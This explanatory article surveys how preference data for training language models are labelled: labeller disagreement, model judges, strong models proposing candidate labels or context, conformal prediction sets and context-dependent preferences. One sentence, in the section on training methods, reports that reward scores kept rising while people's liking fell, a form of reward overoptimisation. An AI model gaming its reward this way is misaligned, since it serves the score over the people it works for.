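# Using a strong model to propose labels, context and criteria for preference data

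## Preference data and the split between proposing and choosing

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of language models collect them in large numbers and train on them to move a model towards what people want. The best-known procedure for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert also writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people and models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. At first people made all the comparisons, and later language models made many of them on their own. In a third arrangement, a strong model supplies material for the judgement, such as possible labels or background missing from the request, and a smaller model or a person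 makes the choice.

### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is used throughout. The prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A lists the fruit's vitamin C, manganese and fibre and traces the topping to Sam Panopoulos in Canada in the 1960s. Response B argues that pineapple widens a pizzeria's market and has raised sales.

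Each response is a single paragraph that ends by announcing what the essay will cover, not a five-paragraph essay, and a label of "A" or "B" would not show this. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often only better than the other, not correct in any absolute sense. Labels can also lose detail. In some early projects, people marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced the marks to a binary signal for training.

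To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score s and only the difference between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that a labeller picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Under this model, labellers will therefore sometimes disagree even when one response is assumed to be better. Two labellers choosing independently between A and B at these odds will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

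Developers can use the labels to train a model in two ways. In the first, they fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, so that its scores, put through the formula, make the recorded labels probable. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The second way, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. It applies the same formula to the language model itself, scoring a response by how much more probable training has made it. In both, wrong labels become part of what the model is trained to match. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, gives an example of what can result: as training against a reward model fitted to human labels continued, people liked the resulting models more at first and then less, while the reward scores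 kept rising.

### Why labellers disagree

Most prompts leave the asker's purpose unspecified. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the asker lives. Pitis and colleagues suspect that most preference labels are conditional and would flip under some reasonable assumption about the asker. Suppose half the labellers of the pizza pair imagine a nutrition class and favour A 73% of the time, while the other half imagine a business competition and favour B 73% of the time. The pooled data then show an even split, and a reward model fitted to them will score the responses as equally good, although hardly anyone in either group believes they are.

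Quality also has several dimensions. One response may be more accurate and the other easier to follow, and a labeller who gives a single label must weigh accuracy against clarity without recording how. Ziegler and colleagues, quoted by Pitis and colleagues, found consistent labelling "difficult for honest labelers (including the authors!)".

People are commonly said to agree on about 65% of binary comparisons. Pitis and colleagues cite two works for this figure. One is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chat models. Pairs of labellers agreed on 63% of first-turn answers and 67% of second-turn ones, but ties counted as a third option, so chance alone would have given 33%. With ties left out, agreement rose to 81% and 82%, against a chance level of 50%. *AlpacaFarm* reports a two-way figure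 closer to the usual one, with a crowdworker's choice matching the majority vote of three people in 66% of cases.

Later measurements of agreement vary just as widely. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and found 71.4% pairwise agreement, which was higher on law than on the arts. *TaP* (2025), a project on automated preference data, found nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts. Part of the variation probably reflects how different the two responses were. AlpacaFarm's pairs were two samples from one small model, whereas TaP's came from two different models. In the MT-Bench data, agreement between people and GPT-4 rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two answering models widened.

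Finding the contested pairs once and setting them aside may not work, because which pairs people disagree on can depend on the labelling format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs, two students to a pair, first in one format and then in another. The students agreed 59% of the time when they chose between A, B and no preference, and 54% of the time when they rated each response alone from 1 to 5 and the researchers inferred a preference from the ratings. But the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly not those that caused it in the other (the overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Labellers can also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response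 in 68.0% of them. Where the first verdict had been "slightly better", they did so in 17 out of 29. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good share of the disagreement in preference data is noise within a single labeller.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an automatic labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its human agreement rate of 71.4% as a practical upper bound. In the example above, a labeller who always picks the answer people are more likely to prefer matches a random person 73% of the time, while two random people match each other only 61% of the time. Similarly, in the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn comparisons without ties, while people agreed with one another on 81%.

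### Labelling by a model alone

Human labels are noisy, slow to collect and expensive, so developers began to have a model produce them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) established this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harm.

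A language model in this role is called a judge, and judges soon became cheaper than human labellers. In *AlpacaFarm*, a pool of prompted models agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, one point below a human labeller, and cost $12 per thousand comparisons instead of $300. Capability also mattered. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert says that model-made training data became workable when models of GPT-4's class arrived. It is not publicly known how the developers of the newest models mix human and machine preferences.

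Human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic data is low in noise and high in bias, according to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on the subject. Collecting more labels partly cancels random errors but not a model judge's systematic ones. The model annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw the same tendency and read it as a possible sign of shared bias.

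A label that records only the judge's choice also doesn't show the reasons for it. If a judge picks response A for the pizza prompt, nobody can tell from the label whether it assumed a nutrition class, checked the history, or merely liked the list of minerals. Bai and colleagues tried to make the reasons visible by having the model write out its reasoning before it answered, but the same model still made the final choice.

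### Proposers and selectors

The alternative is to have one party propose and another choose. The proposer is a strong model that supplies possible labels, context, criteria or evidence. The selector is a smaller model or a person who uses that material to make the final choice. Models were already contributing more than verdicts. The survey *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists confidence scores, contextual details, rationales and written feedback among the things that annotating models produce, and the split adds a rule about who makes the final choice.

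In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to sort texts into categories and to name every category that might apply when it was unsure. A small model then learned to pick one. The labels that the proposer lists as possible for an item form its candidate set, and coverage is the share of items whose candidate set contains the correct label. For the pizza pair, a proposer might well return both "A is better" and "B is better", which would be honest but would not help the selector, because it excludes neither label. On a five-point scale, a candidate set of "A slightly better" and "about the same" would at least rule out a strong preference for either response.

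Context is information absent from the prompt, such as who is asking and why, that can change which response is better. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two scenarios for the pizza prompt. In one, a high-school student needs the essay for a nutrition class and wants credible facts and some history, which favours A. In the other, a student preparing for a business competition wants the economic case, which favours B. People who judged a sample of 100 such cases without seeing the intended label agreed with it 95% of the time, well above the agreement rates for comparisons that leave the purpose open.

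A proposer can also state a criterion without describing who is asking. For the same pair, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one criterion about verified nutritional and historical facts and another about the economic impact on the food industry. A rubric extends this to a list of separately checkable criteria. One obvious item here would be "has five paragraphs", which both responses would fail, and the simple comparison did not show that.

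Evidence and critiques bear on whether a response is right. For response A, a proposer might find a source on Panopoulos; for response B, it might point out that the claim about rising sales comes without a figure. The MT-Bench study includes a small test of how much such material can help. GPT-4, judging answers to ten maths questions, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The proposer and the selector were the same model, and the study notes that GPT-4 could already solve problems that it misjudged, because it was misled by the answers it was judging. Twenty trials on a model from 2023 prove little about current systems, but they suggest that some of the gain comes from separating the steps, and not only from adding a stronger model.

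These forms overlap. A criterion about economic impact gives the selector much the same information as the story of the business competition. At the extreme, as Pitis and colleagues observe, the "context" could be a sentence naming the preferred response, in which case the proposer has made the choice.

Developers hope the split will bring three benefits. A strong model's knowledge can inform the label without that model making the final decision. Choosing may cost less, because a small model can handle most items, or a person can decide faster and with better information than the pair alone provides. The reasons are also recorded, so someone who disputes a label can check whether the assumed context was wrong or the judgement based on it was.

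All of this depends on whether the selector can notice a bad proposal, and there is reason to doubt that it can. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, though the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful. In the MT-Bench study, labellers who had disagreed with GPT-4 were then shown its judgement. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Nobody established who had been right, so the labellers may have been recognising their own mistakes or being swayed by the answer they were shown, an effect called anchoring.

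Model selectors can also fail in the opposite direction, by following a worthless criterion too faithfully. Pitis and colleagues gave judges an absurd criterion, under which the ratings should be random and agreement with the original labels should drop to 50%. Prometheus-2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, still matched the original labels on 88% of one data set, as if it had ignored the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo dropped to 49%, which is a perfect result on this test. But a selector that follows a worthless criterion this closely offers no protection against a careless proposer.

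Xia and colleagues' method includes a partial safeguard against candidate sets that omit the correct label. If the small model's top label during training falls outside the candidate set, the method treats the correct answer as probably missing from the set and leaves the item out of training unless the small model becomes very confident in its label. This works only if the small model has learned enough from the other items for its disagreement with the proposer to be well founded.

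## Proposing several possible labels and choosing among them

A model that must give exactly one label gives one even when it is guessing, and nobody can later identify the guesses in the finished data. Xia and colleagues consider this wasteful, because a model that is uncertain between two labels can often still rule out the others. They designed their method, CanDist, to keep that information. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) listed the possible labels, and RoBERTa-Base, a small text classifier from 2019, learned to choose among them. The tasks were ordinary text classification, in which every item has one correct label, so only part of the method carries over to preference pairs.

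### From lists to single labels

One of the tasks, TREC, is to sort questions by the type of answer they need: an abbreviation, a description, an entity, a human being, a location or a number. Xia and colleagues wrote two alternatives to the usual prompt, which instructs the model to pick one of the six. The first lists the same six types and adds, "If you are unsure about your answer, please include other potential choices." The second instructs the model to give all possible choices. GPT-3.5 rarely gave more than one label with the first prompt, averaging 1.07 per question, but averaged 1.70 with the second.

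The small model (the student) then trains on the lists. At first its target for each question is an even split over the listed labels. After that, the target comes from the student's own latest predictions. CanDist keeps the probabilities p of the labels on the list s, drops the rest and rescales what remains so that it sums to one:

q(j) = p(j) / Σ p(k), summing over the labels k in s, if j is in s; otherwise q(j) = 0

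Suppose the list is "entity, human being" and the student gives 0.45 to entity, 0.15 to human being and 0.10 to each of the other four labels. The target becomes 0.75 for entity and 0.25 for human being. This can work because neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many items before they memorise exceptions. If "human being" is on nearly every list for questions that begin with "who", and the other labels on those lists vary, the student will learn to favour "human being" even though no single list showed which label was correct.

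The filter mentioned earlier sets aside items for which the student's top label is not on the list. An item returns only if the student's confidence in its own label passes a threshold of at least 0.95, and that label then becomes the target. Until then, the student is still trained to give similar answers to the question and to a paraphrase of it.

The last step, sharpening, applies to items that look reliable. Among the items that the student assigns to each label, CanDist selects the 40% to 60% whose predictions are closest to their targets. It then shifts those targets slightly further toward the more probable label, so that 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.78 and 0.22. Selecting separately for each label prevents easy categories from dominating the selection.

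Most of the benefit comes from the rescaling. On TREC, a plain version without these steps reached 82.5% test accuracy with the list-all prompt. Rescaling raised this to 85.5%, adding the filter raised it to 86.6%, and adding sharpening and the return of confident items raised it to 87.8%. Xia and colleagues tuned settings such as the threshold on each task's labelled validation set, so the method used some human labels.

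### Measuring a candidate set

A longer list is more likely to contain the correct label, but it leaves more for the selector to do. Xia and colleagues measure the first with coverage and the second with search-space reduction, which is the average of (C − |s|) / (C − 1), where C is the number of possible labels and |s| is the length of the list. When the list contains the correct label, this is the share of the wrong labels that it removes. (Xia and colleagues call it "β-coverage", which invites confusion.) The F1 score combines the two:

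F1 = 2 × coverage × reduction / (coverage + reduction)

Four preference pairs on a five-point scale show how this works:

| Gold label | Candidate set | Covered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better | A slightly better | yes | 1 |
| About the same | A slightly better, about the same | yes | 0.75 |
| B much better | B slightly better, B much better | yes | 0.75 |
| B slightly better | About the same | no | 1 |

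Coverage is 0.75, reduction is 0.875 and F1 is 0.81. If the proposer had given only the first label on each list, it would have been right one time in four, with a coverage of 0.25, a reduction of 1 and an F1 of 0.40.

On the real tasks, the list-all prompt raised coverage from 71% to 89% on TREC and from 62% to 89% on medical abstracts, and its lists never averaged more than two labels. F1 is a less dependable guide, because the penalty for an extra label depends on how many labels the task has. A second label lowers the reduction score by 1/76 on a set of banking queries with 77 labels, but by a third on AG News, which has four. On AG News, the list-all prompt raised coverage from 89% to 97% but lowered F1 from 94 to 86. A selector that is good at telling two labels apart would surely do better with the longer lists.

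### Results on six tasks

Xia and colleagues compared CanDist with a student trained on GPT-3.5's single labels and with FreeAL, a 2023 method that also trains on single labels but takes precautions against wrong ones. The last column gives results for the same small model trained on human labels. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Task (number of labels) | Single labels | FreeAL | CanDist, add if unsure | CanDist, list all | Human labels |
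|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 81.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Medical abstracts (5) | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| DBpedia (14) | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| AG News (4) | 88.3 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| RCT (5) | 67.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
| Banking (77) | 72.4 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 93.3 |

CanDist came out ahead on every task, but usually not by much. Its largest gain by far was 5.5 points over FreeAL on TREC, whose test set has only 500 questions. On the other five tasks, the better variant gained between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Human labels did hardly better on medical abstracts and DBpedia, so there was almost no room to improve on those tasks. There was much more room on RCT (sentences from medical abstracts) and the banking queries, but CanDist closed only 14% and 9% of the gap between FreeAL and human labels.

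It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain with the models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The lead on TREC shrank to 2.6 points with GPT-4o as the proposer (96.4% for the list-all variant against 93.8% for FreeAL) and to 2.9 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Lists may matter less when the proposer makes fewer mistakes, but that would not explain the Llama result, because Llama labelled TREC about as well as GPT-3.5.

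Pooling 40 separate answers from GPT-3.5 gave a coverage of 84% on TREC and a test accuracy of 82.3%. A single list-all request did better on both, at a fraction of the cost. Xia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 choose from its own add-if-unsure lists in a second prompt. Averaged over the six training sets, its choice was right about 75% of the time, barely more often than when it gave a single label straight away, while the student reached about 79%. The lists alone therefore did little for GPT-3.5, which labelled one item at a time, whereas the student could learn from patterns across thousands of lists. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by having small models vote first and a large model review the items on which they disagree.

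### Why two labels can tolerate more noise than one

Xia and colleagues also offer a proof that lists make a student more tolerant of the proposer's errors. They treat the proposer as a classifier that learned from partly wrong labels. Let R(c→c) be the share of items of class c with the correct label and R(c→c′) the share whose label had flipped to c′. The proposer, and any student trained on its top label, gets every item right only if, for every wrong label c′,

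R(c→c) > R(c→c′) + θ / (φ − θ)

Here θ is the weight that training gives to an item's own label, and φ − θ is the weight it gives to the labels of other items in the same class. The extra term disappears for a student trained on the proposer's top two labels, and the correct label then only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

Suppose θ is 0.1, φ is 0.6, half the items in a class have the correct label, and 35% share the same wrong one. Consider an item with that wrong label. The correct label receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the rest of the class. The wrong label receives 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 from the rest of the class and 0.1 from the item itself, for a total of 0.275, so it wins. With two-label lists, the item's own list gives each label 0.05. The rest of the class gives the correct label 0.25 and the wrong label 0.21, so the correct label wins.

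The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the classes are the same size, the number of items is unlimited, all items within a class are equally similar, and a linear approximation replaces the step that turns the classifier's scores into probabilities. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are not classifiers of this kind. I think a more serious limitation is that whenever the theorem's condition holds, the top two labels always include the correct one. The theorem therefore concerns lists with 100% coverage, whereas GPT-3.5's list-all lists had between 79% and 99%, so the proof shows how a list can help but does not guarantee that CanDist will.

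The advantage disappears when there are only two possible labels, because every list of two contains both labels, every target is an even split, and the student ends up scoring the two labels equally.

### What carries over to preference labels

An ordinary preference pair has only two possible labels, so a proposer that lists both has in effect abstained. CanDist's steps then have no effect. Rescaling over both labels returns the student's own prediction, so the target never corrects it, and the filter can never find a top-ranked label outside the list. Listing both labels still indicates that the pair is uncertain. A developer could leave it to a student that has learned from clearer pairs, drop it, or send it to a person.

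F1 can even fall when a proposer signals doubt. Suppose a proposer is fairly sure about 80 of 100 pairs and labels 60 of those 80 correctly. On the other 20 it would be right half the time. If it must always choose one label, coverage is 0.70, reduction is 1 and F1 is 0.82. If it lists both labels for the 20 doubtful pairs, coverage, reduction and F1 are all 0.80. F1 is lower even though the proposer has withheld ten wrong labels along with ten correct ones.

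A set of labels can narrow the choice more on a five-point scale, where a set of two removes three of the four wrong answers. But the metrics ignore the order of the points on the scale. A set containing "A slightly better" and "A much better" identifies the winner and leaves only the margin open, while a set containing "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" has the same size and reduction score but doesn't identify the winner. A developer who plans to convert the labels to a binary signal would do better to count how often the set identifies a winner and how often that winner is correct.

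Preference data also don't always fit the assumption that each item has one correct label. GPT-3.5 may list two types for a question because it can't determine the right one, whereas a proposer may list both responses to the pizza prompt because people with different purposes would choose differently. In the second case, training the student towards a single label would erase a disagreement worth keeping. A reward model could in principle replace the student, since it also learns from many pairs at once, but Xia and colleagues describe their method as limited to text classification for now.

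### Coverage as a ceiling

If the selector may choose only from the list, every item whose list lacks the correct label is lost, however good the selector is. It follows that

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered items

With 89% coverage, as on TREC, a selector that is right on 90% of the covered items reaches 80% accuracy overall. To match the 71% that GPT-3.5 achieved with single labels, it has to be right on about 80% of the covered items. Longer lists raise coverage but usually lower the selector's accuracy on the covered items.

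*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes of how well a person might choose from a list of labels. An expert verifier finds the correct label whenever it is on the list, so the verifier's accuracy equals coverage. A random guesser picks any label on the list. With 90% coverage and two labels on every list, the verifier would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. The simulation calculates accuracy separately for each class, which is sensible for preference scales too, because a proposer that hardly ever lists "much better" could have high overall coverage and still make that label almost impossible to choose.

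If a selector can choose labels outside the proposed list, coverage no longer limits its accuracy, which gains a second term, (1 − coverage) × accuracy on uncovered items. CanDist's student can do this. With the add-if-unsure prompt, it labelled 80.9% of TREC's training questions correctly, although the lists covered only 74.7%. At least six percentage points must therefore have come from labels that GPT-3.5 had not listed. However, a weak selector can also choose a wrong label from outside a list that contains the correct one.

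### Shortlists with a chosen coverage

Prompted lists have no guaranteed coverage, so the developer can only measure it by checking them against gold labels. Conformal prediction fixes the coverage in advance and lets the length of the list vary. The usual procedure, described in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), needs a model that gives a probability to every label, as well as a calibration set of items with known correct labels that the model did not train on.

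Suppose there are 99 calibration items and the developer accepts an error rate of 10%. The developer scores each item as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, then takes the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new item then contains every label with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the five labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the set has two labels. If it gives one label 0.93, the set has one. If the probabilities are 0.28, 0.25, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.10, the set has four.

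The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new item comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. Inaccurate model probabilities make the sets longer or less informative, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

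Coverage is guaranteed only on average, though. A method that covers 98% of easy items and 58% of hard ones still has 90% coverage if 80% of the items are easy. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes present the guarantee as if it applied to each individual case. The guarantee also fails if new items differ from the calibration items, as they might when a developer calibrates on short chat answers and then labels long reports.

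For binary preference labels, meeting the guarantee can require listing both labels for most pairs. Suppose labellers favour the better response 73% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry example with scores one point apart, and the calibration set records one labeller's choice per pair. A set with only the more popular response then misses the recorded choice 27% of the time. To keep the total error at 10%, at most 37% of the pairs can have a single-label set, and at least 63% must list both. Calibrating against the majority vote of several labellers would reduce this noise, but each gold label would cost more.

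### Experiments with people

Two experiments from 2024 gave people sets of possible labels and reached different conclusions. Both used conventional classifiers rather than the kind of language model that now writes labels, and neither dealt with preferences.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds (20 labels), naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels), and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to (10 labels). Participants received no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. Cresswell and colleagues matched the coverage of the two kinds of help, so the main differences were that conformal sets were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 labels) and varied in length with the model's uncertainty.

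People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. The gain was largest when the set contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size on the emotion task from 2.5 to 2.8 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster, and on the emotion task people were fastest without any help.

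In the emotion task, people also stayed well below the ceiling. The sets included the correct label for 91.8% of the comments, so participants were right on at most about 64% of those comments. The model's first guess alone was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate than the people it was helping on the name task. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, which may have taught them how far to trust the sets. Preference labellers seldom get such feedback.

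The second experiment was larger and less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labelled photographs using any of 1,000 labels. A quarter got no help, and the others saw the model's top label, its top ten, or a conformal set built for 95% coverage. Each person labelled four clean photographs, similar to those the model had trained on, and twelve that the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost. Everyone could search for labels that were not shown.

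Zhang and colleagues conclude that sets reduced accuracy on familiar images compared with top-k lists and improved it on unfamiliar ones. Their breakdown is more mixed:

| Images | Average set length | Top 1 | Top 10 | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
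| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, clean or distorted, sets did not help and often made results worse, because the model's first guess was correct and the other labels distracted from it. On hard clean images, short sets did best, although the uncertainty intervals overlap, and accuracy dropped to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 52 labels. Sets helped most clearly on hard distorted images, where they contained the correct label for 90% of the images, compared with only 60% or 20% for the top ten.

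On the hard distorted images with shorter sets, unaided participants scored 23.6%, and the sets nearly doubled their accuracy. On those with longer sets, unaided participants scored 52.2%, about the same as participants with a set, while those with a top-ten list scored 30.1% because they followed lists that mostly lacked the correct label. Participants also sometimes passed over the correct label when it was shown. When they mislabeled clean images, the correct label had been in the set 60% of the time and in the top-ten list 80% of the time.

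The number of labels probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Cresswell and colleagues' sets were short enough to take in at a glance, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' sets ran to dozens of labels. In the larger study, the top-k lists also showed the model's confidence in each label and the sets did not, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the lists. A five-point preference scale is closer in size to the smaller tasks, which is mildly encouraging. But both studies scored answers against known correct answers, while a labeller comparing two essays has to decide what "better" means as well as recognise it.

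### No single correct way to use a set

Hullman and colleagues find no general answer to how a person should use a conformal prediction set. Given a well-calibrated probability for each label, someone who knows nothing the model doesn't can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. A set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. Its value depends on what the person doesn't know, since someone who understood perfectly how the items relate to their labels would gain nothing from it.

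They describe several strategies for choosing from a set of proposed labels, based partly on what participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported. Some people form their own view first and then check it against the set. Others consider only the labels in the set and, in the extreme case, treat them all as equally likely. A cautious person might choose the label whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

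These strategies can produce three different labels from the same set. Suppose a proposer returns "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" for the pizza pair, with a stated coverage of 95%. One labeller starts with 40% on the first, 20% on the second and the rest on other labels. After using the set to verify, this labeller has about 63% on A and 32% on B, and chooses A. A labeller who treats the two as equally likely can pick either at random. A cautious labeller who wants to be as few steps from the truth as possible chooses "about the same", which is one step from either label, although it is not in the set.

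A developer can forbid that last choice by restricting people to the listed labels. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023) in which people labelled images more accurately under such a restriction. However, the restriction means that coverage again limits how accurate people can be. It also does not help the labeller of the pizza pair decide between A and B, because the set does not include the essay's purpose.

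## Proposing the missing context before the comparison is judged

Each label for the pizza pair is right for different people, so no list of labels can settle it. A proposer can instead supply the missing purpose before the responses are compared. Pitis and colleagues divide the work this way, first fixing a context, such as an essay for a nutrition class, and then comparing the responses as someone in that context would. Either step can fail without the other, so it helps to know how much each adds to the error in the final label.

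### Separating the two errors

For a person with a definite purpose, response A has some utility and response B has another. Call the difference Δ, with a positive value favouring A. It plays the same role as the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The prompt alone leaves several contexts z possible, so Pitis and colleagues define the overall difference as an average, weighted by how probable each context is given the prompt:

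Δ = Σ p(z) Δ(z)

The pipeline computes the same sum from estimates. The proposer supplies probabilities p̂(z), the selector supplies differences Δ̂(z), and the result is Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂(z). Now add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ̂(z), which is the total the selector would have reached with the true probabilities:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) [Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z) [p(z) − p̂(z)]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

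|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first term on the right is the error from misjudging the pair within a context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong contexts, and it counts most where the choice of response matters most.

Suppose that 80% of the people who send the pizza prompt are writing for a nutrition class, and A is better for them by 1. The other 20% are preparing for a business competition, and B is better for them by 2. The true total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4, so the label should be A. If the proposer estimates 50% for each group, the total becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 and the label becomes B, even if the selector estimates both differences exactly. The first term of the bound is then zero, and the second is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, which accounts for the entire difference between +0.4 and −0.5. Any estimate above two-thirds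 for the nutrition class would have produced A.

The bound limits the size of the error but not the number of wrong labels, since a small error can reverse the label on a close pair. It also assumes that averaging utilities is the right way to combine people's preferences, which ordinary RLHF does not do, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. If the shares were 65% and 35%, the average would be −0.05, which narrowly favours B. But under the Bradley–Terry model the first group would pick A 73% of the time and the second 12%, so about 52% of the labels would favour A. Whether a minority's stronger preference should outweigh the larger group's weaker one is a question about values, so making models more accurate will not settle it.

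A developer can put off estimating how common each purpose is by keeping the context in the record. "Nutrition class: A" and "business competition: B" are both correct labels, however common each purpose is. The estimate matters only when someone wants a single label for the prompt without context.

### Pairs whose label reverses

The procedure also needs a selector that uses the context, and existing data could hardly test whether a selector does. On Preference Bench, which supplies a criterion with each comparison, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labels 85.4% of the time without the criterion and 86.0% with it. Pitis and colleagues therefore built data in which the label cannot be predicted from the prompt alone.

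GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) did almost all of the writing. It started from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, it received six categories from a list of 40, such as "Economic Feasibility" or "Historical Accuracy", and wrote two specific criteria that were not simply opposites. It then wrote two good responses, each of which should win under a different criterion, and checked the result against five requirements, using a prompt stating that most proposals would fail. For each surviving criterion, it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, then checked again. If one half of a pair failed, Pitis and colleagues dropped both halves. This left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, about a quarter of the original number.

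Pitis and colleagues themselves were the people who agreed with 95% of the scenario labels. In a similar blind check of 100 cases with criteria, they agreed with 97%. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the contexts, but not that real users have these purposes. The data are also easier than ordinary preference data, partly by design, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses to suit the criteria. Normally the responses come first and someone has to work out how they differ.

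### How far context helps a selector

The table below shows how often each selector agreed with the labels, in per cent. Without context, the selectors agreed with the reversal labels 50% to 52% of the time, as they should. The last column comes from Multifaceted Bench, a separate data set whose context is a set of standing instructions to the assistant.

| Selector | Criterion given | Scenario given | Multifaceted Bench |
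|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

All four models gained a great deal from context, and more from an explicit criterion than from a story that implied one. The fine-tuned 7B model scored well above the larger models, but two features of the comparison favored it. About 20,000 of its 34,000 training examples came from the reversal data, so the first two columns partly measure its familiarity with that kind of data. GPT-4 Turbo also had to rate each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, while the other models in the table produced finer scores. The 10-point lead on Multifaceted Bench is more persuasive because the fine-tuned model had not trained on that data. It seems safe to conclude that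 a small selector can learn to follow context. After the same training, a model with 2 billion parameters rose from 65.5% to 90.9% on the scenarios.

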